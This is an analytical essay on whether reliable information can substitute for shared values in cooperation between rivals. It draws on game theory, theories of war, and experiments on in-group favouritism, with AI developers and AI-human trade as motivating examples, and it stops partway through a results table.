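# Can information exchange replace shared values as the basis of cooperation? Unlike groups, rival AI developers and rival states

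## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Cooperation between groups that differ in culture, interests or kind is an old subject in economics, political philosophy and game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices). Parties cooperate when each acts in a way that leaves all of them better off than if each had pursued its own immediate gain. A common explanation is that people cooperate with those who resemble them or share their goals. A rival view is that unlike groups can cooperate as long as they can exchange reliable information, meaning information the receiver has good reason to believe even though the sender might gain by lying. The disagreement matters in practice now that companies and governments that distrust each other are building powerful AI systems, and people may have to deal with AI systems whose aims differ from their own.

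Shared values are easy to confuse with likeness. Parties have shared values when they want the same outcomes as ends in themselves, so that one's gain counts as a gain for the other. Likeness is resemblance in group, culture, traits or way of deciding, and it can exist without shared values. For example, two families who both want a house with a sea view have the same taste, which is why they bid against each other.

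### Three readings of the claim

On the *necessity reading*, parties cannot cooperate without reliable information, whatever else they have in common. On the *sufficiency reading*, reliable information is enough by itself, so any two parties who could both gain from a deal will make it and keep it once they are well informed. On the *replacement reading*, information can take the place of shared values, perhaps with help from courts, penalties or the prospect of future dealings.

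Someone can accept the necessity reading and reject the other two, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating evidence for necessity as proof of replacement. The replacement reading matters most to anyone who has to arrange a deal between rivals, since rivals are unlikely to acquire shared values in time.

### Ants, foreigners and robots

People who doubt that advanced AI would trade with humans sometimes say that "we don't trade with ants". They mean that ants have nothing worth buying, and that if they did, people could take it. Katja Grace (2023), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this is broadly wrong. Ants could do useful things that nobody can force them to do, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chasing other insects off crops, carrying adhesive into cracks, or leaving a house before its owner goes to the trouble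 of killing them.

Grace roughly estimates the cost of paying ants to clean a floor. An ant eats about 2 mg a day, so a colony of a million needs about 2 kg of food, which in sugar costs around $3. Paying $5 might draw the ants away from foraging for themselves. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If they need three weeks for a 1.5 kg bandicoot, they move about 70 g a day, more than the roughly 50 g of crumbs Grace imagines on the floor of a small cafeteria. A colony could then clean the floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour. Every number is a guess, but even if the true cost were several times higher, the ants would still cost less than an hour of human work.

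Grace argues that people cannot trade with ants because they cannot tell the ants what they want done or that they would give something in return. AI systems can talk to people, so the comparison with ants fails on the point that matters. Grace also remarks that ants may lack the memory and stable identity to keep a commitment from five minutes ago. She does not make much of this, because a simple exchange, in which the ants leave now and a plate of honey appears in the garden, needs little memory. But in many valuable deals one side performs today and the other next month, and for those deals her remark is a serious objection to any view that only communication is missing.

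The standard reply is that a stronger party may stop needing the weaker one. Grace concedes that at some point people will be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to people. But she answers that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, and that AI systems might become very powerful well before they can do everything people do. Dogs may be a harder case for her argument than ants. People communicate with dogs well enough to train them, but mostly own and breed them rather than bargain with them. So the ant argument somewhat supports the necessity reading but gives very little support to the sufficiency reading.

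The economist Robin Hanson has defended something closer to replacement. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) asks readers to imagine that they must leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place where their skills sell, goods are cheap and nobody preys on them, rather than compare average answers to the World Values Survey. He thinks the same criteria apply to future robots. If robots get what they want mainly by trade, and share with people a mutually acceptable law for settling disputes, it matters little exactly what they want. Once robots far outstrip people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in, because people will have few skills to sell and will depend on neighbours who respect their property. Hanson's hope for that era depends on robots using the same law among themselves as with humans.

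Hanson makes the claim most plainly in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, where he argues that trade, contract, law and treaties keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently. Others need only be similar enough that people know what behaviour to expect from them and can translate their language. In his view, large-scale peace depends far more on commitments and on monitoring key acts than on empathy or similarity. Monitoring (any means by which one party learns what another has done) provides information, but commitment is a separate requirement, so even Hanson does not claim that information alone is enough. He also does not claim that values make no difference, only that worrying about them distracts from better ways to keep the peace.

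On a common definition, an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Matthew Barnett distinguishes systems that try because they share the person's values from systems that try because they benefit from cooperating. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips could do honest work for wages and spend them on paperclips. Barnett expects this second kind of alignment to be much easier to achieve, though he allows that AIs may still need some cultural assimilation and some inclination towards compromise. In legal scholarship, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin 2026) advances a related "law-first approach".

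### The opposing view

The simplest form of the opposing view is that people cooperate with those who resemble them or share their goals, and that dealings with anyone else last only until one side can gain more by force or fraud.

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the argument from values, which Hanson quotes and disagrees with. Chalmers does not expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful AI values scientific progress but is merely neutral about human existence. Hanson himself traces the argument from likeness to our distant ancestors, whose ways of keeping peace worked only among people they knew, who looked, talked and acted like them. He thinks this history explains the fear of strangers but does not justify it.

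Likeness may also help people cooperate by giving them information about each other, a reason the opposing view does not depend on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a couple who lose each other in a department store and meet at the coffee bar without sending a message, because each knows that both love cappuccino. Their shared taste let each predict what the other would do. Experiments are therefore needed to separate the effect of likeness itself from the effect of the information it provides.

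A different objection concerns power. Economists who expect trade between unequals usually appeal to comparative advantage: even a country that needs less labour than its neighbour to make every good gains when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. In David Ricardo's example, England needs 220 hours of work to make a unit each of cloth and wine, Portugal needs 170, and together they can produce more by specialising. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this model assumes each side can refuse the trade and live on its own. Horses never had the option of refusing, and Portugal would lose it if England conquered it. The efficient division of labour between the two countries might stay the same, but what the Portuguese got out of it would then depend on England.

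Hanson's answer would be law, and *Might law save us from uncaring AI* works out when that answer holds. Members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked. Anyone who plots to rob a minority must secretly recruit a majority, and risks punishment each time they approach someone. Even a successful plot sets a precedent, so many of the robbers would have to fear being robbed next. This mechanism doesn't require empathy, but it fails if one agent is stronger than all the rest combined. It is also weaker where a clear line divides "us" from "them", because everyone can then guess which side the others would join. The replacement reading therefore depends on a balance of power that no amount of information will provide.

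### Two games

Game theory can describe more exactly what shared values do and what would have to replace them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* names four payoffs: temptation for a sole defector, reward for each player when both cooperate, punishment for each when both defect, and the sucker's payoff for a sole cooperator. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the game is a dilemma because temptation exceeds reward, reward exceeds punishment, and punishment exceeds the sucker's payoff. The usual numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

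In an assurance game, often called a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so. *Social Dilemmas* tells the usual story of a hunter who waits for a stag he can catch only with his partner's help, then sees a rabbit. He would rather have the stag, but he does better to take the rabbit if his partner has left. The same four numbers can represent this game if the two highest are swapped.

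| First player | Second player | First player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | First player's payoff in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 (temptation) | 3 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 (reward) | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 (punishment) | 1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 (sucker's payoff) | 0 |

Let p be the probability the first player assigns to the second player cooperating. In the assurance game, cooperating yields 5p on average and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so cooperating is better whenever p is above one third. Believable news that raises p from 0.2 to 0.5 would lead a sensible player to cooperate instead of defect, so information can be enough to produce cooperation in this game.

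In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 3p and defecting yields 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is larger for every value of p. A player who is certain that the other will cooperate therefore still does better by defecting. Shared values would solve the problem. If each player counts the other's points as fully as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is best whatever the other does. With these numbers, this holds as long as each player counts the other's points at more than two thirds of its own.

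A penalty can have the same effect. If anyone who defects loses more than 2 points, cooperating is again the better choice in every case, even though neither player's values have changed. But whoever imposes the penalty has to know who defected. This is a simple example of the replacement reading, in which information makes it possible to change the payoffs and the changed payoffs produce the cooperation. Repeated play can have a similar effect, since a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

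Much therefore depends on which game the parties are in, and they may be mistaken about it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, disputes the common description of AI development as an arms race, in which each side does better by going fast whatever the other does. She argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". If she is right, the payoffs may be closer to those of an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, and believable information could achieve a good deal more than it would in an arms race.

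### What the information is about

To find out which game it is in, a party needs to know whether the other side prefers joint restraint to a lead or only says so. Information about the other side's capabilities helps it judge whether that side can carry out its threats and promises, but a party that reveals its capabilities may also show a rival where it is weak. Punishing a party or rewarding its good behaviour requires information about what it has done. A player in an assurance game would most like to know what the other side intends. This information is the hardest to make believable, because nobody can inspect an intention directly and a party can change its intentions after announcing them.

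Cooperation can also depend on who else has the information. Suppose that every student comes to class knowing that the instructor, Peter, will be late, but each thinks that only she knows. Then one of them says aloud, "Peter told me he will be late again." Nobody has learned anything new about Peter, but each student now knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this common knowledge. In an assurance game, a player who privately learns that her partner is willing to cooperate may still hold back because she fears he does not know that she is willing too. A public announcement that both are willing removes that fear if both believe it.

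Even common knowledge does not guarantee cooperation, as an example from David Hume shows. Two farmers, Alan and Fiona, each need the other's help to bring in the corn, and Alan's ripens first. If Fiona helps him, he will have his harvest in by the time she needs him, and will have nothing more to gain from her. She foresees this and does not help, so both lose part of their crop. Each knows the payoffs and that the other is rational, and each knows that the other knows these things. Better information would not help them, because Fiona is already reasoning correctly from what she knows when she decides to stay at home. Alan may even be sincere when he promises to return the favour. This is a commitment problem, in which the deal fails because one party will later have reason to break it and both know this now. The sufficiency reading is therefore false for a single exchange of this kind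 with nobody to enforce it.

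## Working out what stands in the way of a deal

More information would not save Alan and Fiona's deal, but it might save a deal that fails because one side is mistaken about the other. A well-known method for telling such cases apart comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when they know war is destructive. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of land or power the war produced, and avoid the damage.

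Fearon set aside leaders who are irrational or who leave others to suffer the harm of war, and asked what could stop two sensible parties from agreeing. He found three possible obstacles: one side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, one side cannot commit to keeping the deal, or the prize cannot be divided. The reasoning also applies outside war, and Fearon notes that legal scholars explain costly lawsuits in much the same way.

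### The range of deals that beat fighting

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, A wins with probability 0.6, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. On average, a fight is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A will therefore accept any share above 0.5, and B will accept any split that leaves A less than 0.7, so both prefer any split between those limits to fighting.

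Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of fighting, so its width equals their combined costs. Each side's costs are measured relative to what it would gain by winning, so a side that cares little about the prize counts as having high costs. The range exists even if neither side cares about the other, provided that there is a true probability of A winning, neither side prefers a gamble to a sure share of the same average value, and any split is possible.

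### When one side knows something the other does not

Now suppose that B puts A's chance of winning at only 0.35. B then expects 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from a fight and will concede at most 0.45. A can get 0.5 by fighting, so no deal is possible. A deal becomes possible once B raises its estimate of A's chance above 0.4, even if B doesn't learn the whole truth. In general, no deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of A's chance differ by more than their combined costs of fighting, which here are 0.2. The lower these costs are, the smaller the mistake that can prevent a deal.

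The parties can also agree about who would win and still fight. Suppose A does not know whether a fight would cost B 0.1 or 0.3, and thinks the higher figure has a probability of 0.6. If A demands 0.7, B gives in either way. If A demands 0.9, B gives in only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.5 to A on average. A therefore expects 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 from the larger demand. This is better than a certain 0.7 on average, although it carries a 40 percent risk of a fight.

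A could ask whether B's costs are high or low, but B would say they are low either way. If they are high, B gains by lying, because A would then demand only 0.7 if it believed the answer. A knows this and ignores the answer. Fearon proves more generally that, if A does not choose its demand at random, statements that B loses nothing by making change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. A statement is believable only if the other side can check it or if a bluffing party would lose too much by making it.

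In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who had expected "some blustering" from St. Petersburg. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. If the Russians had known this too, they might have made the concessions Japan had been seeking. But they had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

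Fearon himself is unsure how often private information about strength causes wars. If it often did, we would expect leaders to lower their own estimate of winning when an opponent refuses to back down, but he knew of no clear case of this. He suspects that leaders with the same facts often reason about them differently. If so, sharing more facts may not settle the disagreement.

Learning more about an opponent can also make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became surer of what he wanted, and so surer that it would refuse. Germany might still have been uncertain whether Britain would stand firm. Powell accepts that this explanation fits the events of 1939, but finds it hard to reconcile with Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940. Long civil wars are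 also hard to explain by a lack of information, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other's strength and determination quite well. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

### When one side will want to break the deal later

Here is an example of a failure that information cannot fix. Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each of five rounds, and a fight decides who gets it in all the rounds that remain. A fight still costs each side 0.1, and later rounds count as much as the first. B's chance of winning is 0.4 in round one and 0.1 from round two onwards. A makes the offers from round two and cannot commit to them in advance. Both sides know all of this.

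Fighting now is worth 5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.9 to B. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole prize in round one, which is worth 1. After that, A will offer only what B could get by fighting over the last four rounds, which is 4 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to B, so B fights.

A fight in round one leaves both sides worse off than a steady split would. The fight is worth 5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.9 to A, while a split of 0.6 to 0.4 in every round would give A 3 and B 2. But from round two B would accept less than 0.1 a round, and B knows that A will offer only that. Letting B make the later offers would not help enough, because A could get 4 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 3.5 by fighting in round two. That leaves B at most 0.5 from the last four rounds and 1.5 in total.

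Powell's general condition for this kind of failure is that the shift in power is larger than what the parties save by not fighting. In the example, the value of fighting to A rises by 0.6 between the first two rounds, from 2.9 to 3.5, while peace saves only 0.2. The speed of the shift also matters. If B's chance fell to 0.3 in round two and to 0.1 only in round three, A could keep the peace by giving B 0.8 in round one and 0.9 in round two.

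Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, not necessarily because it expects an attack. A concession can itself cause the shift in power. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought were needed to defend Leningrad, largely because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. Both countries suffered heavy losses in the war that followed.

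An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem without any long-term change in power. In the one-round example, suppose that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by 0.15. A could then get 0.65 by attacking and B could get 0.45, so a deal that kept both at peace would have to give them 1.1 in total from a prize worth 1. The prospect of future dealings may not help, because the victim of a successful first strike may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that advantages this large often cause wars. Even the leaders of 1914, who believed strongly in striking first, had been living in peace with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of possible deals and make the other obstacles worse.

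The rising side can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. In the five-round example, A only has to keep B's later chance of winning at 0.25 or above, since B can then get 1 + 4 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 1.9 from peace. Fearon sees the same logic in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Arms control can work similarly. Information becomes useful only once there is a limit, because the other side must be able to check that the limit is real.

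Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, short of one side destroying the other, and so does not explain how such wars end. That is a serious gap in a theory of war, but it matters less for explaining why the parties cannot agree before they fight.

### When the prize is indivisible

Some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided between the two sides. Fearon found this obstacle the least convincing of the three, because parties can usually pay each other, trade concessions on other issues, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

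Powell argues that indivisible goods never rule out a deal by themselves. Suppose A and B cannot split the prize in the first example, where a fight is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A lottery that A wins with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both would prefer it to fighting. But whichever party lost would have nothing and be tempted to fight, since A could still expect 0.5 from a fight and B 0.3. The parties therefore have a commitment problem and need a way to hold the loser to the result.

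The same argument applies to parties who would rather gamble than share. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines an agent for whom twice the resources are worth four times as much. A guaranteed half of the resources would give it a quarter of the full value, while a 50% chance of getting them all would give it half on average. Such an agent would refuse an equal split, but it should still prefer a lottery that uses up no resources to a fight that uses up many.

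Sacred values are a harder case for Powell's argument. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they may compromise if the other side makes a concession on something it holds sacred. People insulted by an offer of money may also be insulted by a lottery.

### Choosing among several good deals

Even when A and B know all the numbers in the first example, they still have to choose a split between 0.5 and 0.7. Whatever A gains within that range B loses, and if both hold out they may end up fighting. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), found disputes of this kind in broadcasting, the allocation of radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing. States disagreed about which good outcome to choose, rather than being stuck with one they could all improve on, and their interests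 and relative power explain what they settled on. Better knowledge may therefore not produce agreement, because each side may understand that a deal would give it less than it could get.

The best reply is that such disputes are easier to settle than a prisoner's dilemma. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges gives the example of two friends who would rather go to any concert together than go alone, though one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If one learns that the other is already at the Bach concert, she will go there too. Neither then gains by leaving, so nobody has to enforce the agreement. Knowing what the other has done is enough when one side moves first or can bind itself to a choice. It may not be enough when both choose at the same time, or when they will meet again and each holds out now to get its way later.

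Knowing less can even help negotiators reach a deal. Torges quotes Oran Young's argument that negotiators who know exactly which deals are possible turn at once to getting the best one for themselves. Negotiators who are unsure have a reason to explore the possibilities together, and although they may miss the best deals, they are less likely to end in a long stalemate. So it can help to agree on a general rule before anyone knows whom it will favour.

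### When a rival would gain more

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argues that states with no government above them worry about relative gains. A partner that gains more from a deal today may be a more dangerous rival later, so a state may refuse a deal that would make it better off. Suppose a trade deal would give state A a gain of 3 and state B a gain of 2, and B subtracts three times the gap from its own gain. B then values the deal at 2 − 3 = −1 and turns it down, and more accurate figures would not change its decision.

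A could pay B 0.5, which would give each of them 2.5 and close the gap. Such compensation works unless the parties care only about the gap, in which case they have no reason to trade. But a better reply to Grieco considers why B cares about the gap. If B fears that A will use its advantage against it, the obstacle is again a commitment problem, and its severity depends on how much the deal would change the balance of power.

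Powell studies this for bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as strategic territory. When small concessions change the probability of winning only slightly, the parties can go on making deals. Fighting is sure to follow only if a concession makes that probability jump. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), or about 0.11 when fighting destroys a tenth. Many unequal gains are too small to reach that threshold. Grieco's worry is reasonable for a deal that suddenly gives one side a decisive advantage, which could easily exceed it.

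### When both sides want the same thing

Shared values do not guarantee cooperation either. Suppose two relief teams each have half of the medicine for an epidemic, and both care only about how many people survive. If the first team gives its half to the second, which is closer to the worst-hit towns, 100 people will live. If it keeps its half, it can save 60. But the first team cannot be sure that the second is honest, and giving the medicine to thieves would save nobody. It should therefore hand over its half only if it is more than 60 percent sure that the second team is honest. If it is only 50 percent sure, it will keep the medicine and 40 people will die needlessly, even though both teams have the same goal. The second team cannot remove this doubt by saying that it wants to save lives, because thieves would say the same.

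Agents can also fail to coordinate when they know they share a goal but don't know what the others will do. If the two teams can help only by going to the same town but can't talk, they may go to different towns. A single message would solve this, since neither team has a reason to lie. Fearon thinks two states would easily solve such a problem by talking. Large groups find it harder. People who all want to remove a dictator, and would risk their lives to do it, may still stay at home because each expects to be alone in the street. They need a public message that creates common knowledge.

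Messages may not be enough if the parties start from different expectations. Torges describes a case in which one side thinks its threat is believable and the other thinks it is a bluff, and argues that such differences can persist. He also points to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments would have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe and still came close to starting one. That example supports a weaker conclusion, because the two governments shared a horror of nuclear war but had rival aims in most other respects. If two agents have the same goals and both know it, they have much less reason to lie or break a deal, but they need reliable information to find out that their goals match.

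### Which obstacles information removes

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not enough to explain why a particular war broke out, because that depends partly on chance. Finding an obstacle is therefore more useful for deciding what to fix than for predicting whether talks will fail. A useful test is whether the deal would still fail if each side knew everything the other knows.

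- If the parties disagree about who would win or what the other would accept, believable information usually removes the obstacle. It can also reveal that one side wants more than the other will ever concede.
- If they want to act together but do not know what the other will do, a public message is often enough.
- If they share goals but do not know it, information removes the obstacle as long as an impostor could not send the same message.
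- If one side will later gain by breaking the deal, information alone does not remove the obstacle. The parties need a penalty, valuable future dealings or a limit on the shift in power, and information can show whether these are in place.
- If the prize is indivisible, the parties can use a lottery or compensation, but they still need a way to hold the loser to the result.
- If they disagree about which good deal to choose, it helps to learn that one side has already made a choice it cannot reverse. Learning who would gain most may make agreement harder.
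- If one side fears the other's larger gain, compensation may be enough. If the gain would cause a large and sudden shift in power, information does not remove the obstacle.

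## Testing whether likeness or information does the work

None of the obstacles Fearon describes depends on whether the two sides resemble each other. But people do cooperate somewhat more with those who are like them. If they do so simply because they care more about such people, better information between strangers will not have the same effect. It might have that effect if people do so because they know what to expect from those like them, or because they think others would find and punish a cheat.

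### How much people favour their own group

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled the results of 212 experiments in which people could give something up to benefit a member of their own group or of another. People cooperated more with their own group, with an effect size of d = 0.32. This means the gap between the two averages was 0.32 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals differ. If individual scores follow a bell curve, someone paired with a fellow member will cooperate more than someone paired with an outsider about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if group membership made no difference.

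Favouritism was small (d = 0.19) in dictator games, where one person divides some money and the other can only accept the split, so the first has no need to guess what the other will do. It was more than twice as large (d = 0.42) in games where each player's result depended on what both did. It was also stronger when players chose at the same time than when they moved one after the other, perhaps because someone who has already seen her partner's choice has less need to guess it from the partner's group. Expectations therefore seem to explain much of the favouritism, but they cannot easily explain what remains in dictator games.

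People also favour their compatriots. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each participant played with 12 different partners, each time choosing how much of ten units of money to give away, and the partner received double that amount. Partners came from the same country, came from another country, or had no stated nationality. On average people gave more to compatriots in every country, though in three countries the difference was too small to rule out chance. The overall effect was d = 0.22, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. Most participants played for hypothetical money, but real payments made no clear difference in the three countries where the researchers tried them.

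Favouritism was about equally strong in countries with very different cultures, so the habit is widespread. This does not show whether an Argentinian would rather cooperate with a Spaniard than with a Korean.

The researchers kept half of each person's decisions private and said they would publish the other half online under a pseudonym. People gave slightly more to everyone in public, but they favoured compatriots equally in both conditions. This counts against the idea that people favour their own group only to earn a good reputation within it. But a pseudonym on a website gave people little reputation to protect, since no later partner was going to look it up. People also expected compatriots to give more, and this expectation correlated with the favouritism.

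### The similarity threshold

Ilan Fischer, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, has proposed that likeness can make cooperation the better choice even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Our earlier analysis of that game assumed that the other player was equally likely to cooperate whatever the first player did. Fischer instead uses the probability, s, that the other player will make the *same choice* as the first.

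Here s is the probability that the other player makes the same choice. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates gets 3 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3s. A player who defects gets 1 if the other does too and 5 otherwise, for an average of s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s. Cooperating is better when 3s > 5 − 4s, so s must be above 5/7, or about 0.71. In general, the threshold is (T − S) / (T − S + R − P), where T, R, P and S are the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs. It falls as joint cooperation becomes more valuable compared with joint defection.

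One objection is that two players who choose separately cannot affect each other's choices, so each still does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A player who follows Fischer's rule treats her own choice as evidence of what a similar person will do, and philosophers disagree about whether that is rational. This reasoning is much easier to defend for two copies of one program than for two people who like the same music.

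People seem to behave somewhat as the theory predicts. An experiment with 215 students varied both the payoffs and how similar the players felt. When the threshold was 0.63, 59 percent cooperated if they felt very similar to the other player and 33 percent if they did not. When it was 0.8, the figures were 34 and 25 percent. Making people feel similar may also make them like each other, so these results do not show that the students were following the rule.

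If Fischer is right, likeness works by providing information, because cooperation depends on how well each player can predict the other. A player who overestimates the similarity will do worse as a result. If the true chance of a match is only 0.5, cooperating yields 1.5 on average and defecting yields 3.

### When only one side knows

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues separated caring from expectation by varying what players know. In one condition, both players know which groups they belong to. In the other, only one player knows, and she knows that her partner does not. If people favour their own group because they care about its members, it should not matter what the partner knows. But if they hope that fellow members will return favours or think well of them, they should favour it less when only one player knows, because a partner who does not know the player's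 group cannot treat her as a fellow member.

Yamagishi and Mifune reported in 2008 that people favoured their own group when membership was common knowledge, and other researchers have replicated the result. The 2014 meta-analysis also found stronger favouritism under common knowledge. Yamagishi concluded that people cooperate to keep a good reputation inside their group, where they expect help later, and that reputation matters little outside it.

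In *Unbounded indirect reciprocity*, Romano, Balliet and Wu (2017) object that these experiments do not establish this. The players often met only once, and nobody measured whether concern for reputation explained their choices. Telling both players about their groups may also have made them think more about belonging to one. The experiments do show that sharing a group has more effect when both people know about it, which would be odd if caring about fellow members were the whole explanation.

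### Finding and punishing cheats in Kampala

Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007), in *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, asked why ethnically mixed neighbourhoods organise fewer shared services, such as protection against crime, and tested several explanations on the same people. They chose 300 residents at random from a poor, ethnically mixed part of Kampala, the capital of Uganda, and had them play a series of games with different partners. Some partners were co-ethnics, meaning members of the same ethnic group.

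The researchers tested two possible explanations: that co-ethnics want the same things, and that people care more about co-ethnics. They asked residents which services should come first and how the community should provide them, and found almost no difference between ethnic groups. To test the second explanation, they had residents divide 1,000 shillings, roughly a day's income, between themselves and two people they could see in photographs but who could not see them. Residents gave each recipient 230 shillings on average, and gave co-ethnics no more than anyone else.

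Co-ethnics did not clearly work better together either. Pairs had three minutes to assemble a jigsaw puzzle while a low partition hid each person's pieces from the other. Co-ethnic pairs succeeded 48 percent of the time and other pairs 38 percent, a difference that chance could explain. In another task, one person explained to the other from a distance how to open a combination lock, and there was no sign that co-ethnic pairs did better.

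Being able to find someone seems to have mattered more. The researchers gave 148 residents the photographs, names and parishes of strangers and offered about $12 to anyone who found one within three hours. Residents found 43 percent of the strangers from their own ethnic group and 28 percent of the others, though with so few searches this is fairly weak evidence.

Residents also behaved differently when others could see them. About 40 percent of the players had kept as much as the rules allowed in every round of another dictator game. These selfish players did not favour co-ethnics when they were anonymous, but when recipients could see who was dividing the money, these players gave co-ethnics between 23 and 52 shillings more than others, depending on the definition of a co-ethnic.

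In the prisoner's dilemma, each player had 1,000 shillings to keep or put into a joint project. If both contributed, each received 1,500. If only one did, the contributor received 750 and the other 1,750. The players could see each other's photographs. Overall, 56 percent contributed, and players were 18 percentage points more likely to contribute when paired with a co-ethnic. The researchers then added a third player, the enforcer, who saw both choices and could pay 500 shillings to take away everything a player had earned that round. With an enforcer present, 62 percent contributed, and the gap between co-ethnics and others fell to about zero.

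We can see why from how the enforcers behaved. They punished about a third of defectors and a sixth of contributors. If her partner contributed, a player could expect 5/6 × 1,500 = 1,250 shillings from contributing and 2/3 × 1,750, or about 1,167, from defecting. If her partner defected, she could expect 625 from contributing and about 667 from defecting. On these averages, the enforcer had turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which even a selfish player should contribute if she thinks the chance that her partner will contribute is above one third. This is good evidence for the replacement reading, because the players did not need to share an ethnic group or care about each other.

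The gap may have closed partly because co-ethnics contributed less. If about a fifth of the pairs were co-ethnic, as in the jigsaw game, a rough calculation suggests that contributions between co-ethnics fell from about 70 to 61 percent, while those between other pairs rose from about 52 to 62 percent. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure of the fall. But a penalty may weaken people's existing reasons to cooperate, so an enforcer is probably more useful between strangers than within a group that already cooperates.

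Likeness also affected enforcement. The less selfish enforcers punished 58 percent of defectors when all three players were co-ethnics, but only 35 percent in other groups. An arrangement between unlike groups therefore needs someone who will act against cheats from either side.

Habyarimana and colleagues attribute their results mainly to an understanding among co-ethnics that people should return cooperation and punish cheating. They admit that other explanations remain possible. Players may have seen the prisoner's dilemma as an assurance game and simply expected co-ethnics to contribute, or they may have reasoned as Fischer suggests (the similarity threshold for these payoffs is two thirds). The researchers recommend repeated contact and a free flow of information across ethnic lines. Their results make this advice reasonable, but the researchers did not test it, since each pair of players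 met only once and learned nothing about each other's past behaviour.

In 2020, Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov pooled 1,001 estimates from 87 studies across many countries and found that people in more ethnically diverse places trust others slightly less. The relationship was stronger for trust in neighbours and when researchers measured diversity near people's homes. These are correlations, so we cannot tell from them whether people in diverse places lack shared values or just know less about each other.

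### Reputation across group lines

Yamagishi's theory predicts that people won't try to maintain a good reputation among outsiders. Romano, Balliet and Wu tested this in five online studies. In the first four, participants estimated the number of dots in pictures and were then told they were "overestimators", a deliberately meaningless label. The fifth, with Republicans and Democrats, took place the day after Donald Trump's inaugural address in January 2017.

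In each study, participants had 100 lottery tickets to keep or give away. Their choice could affect their reputation only some of the time, when later partners would see it or when the current partner could send a message to a later partner.

| Participants | Game | Average given, reputation at stake | Average given, reputation not at stake | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 619 | Dictator game | 34.6 | 28.0 | 0.30 |
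| 607 | Contributions to a common pool | 50.9 | 45.1 | 0.20 |
| 613 | Dictator game | 38.5 | 31.7 | 0.28 |
| 360 | Prisoner's dilemma | 43.6 | 32.1 | 0.38 |
| 615 (Republicans and Democrats) | Prisoner's dilemma | 45.4 | 40.7 | 0.16 |

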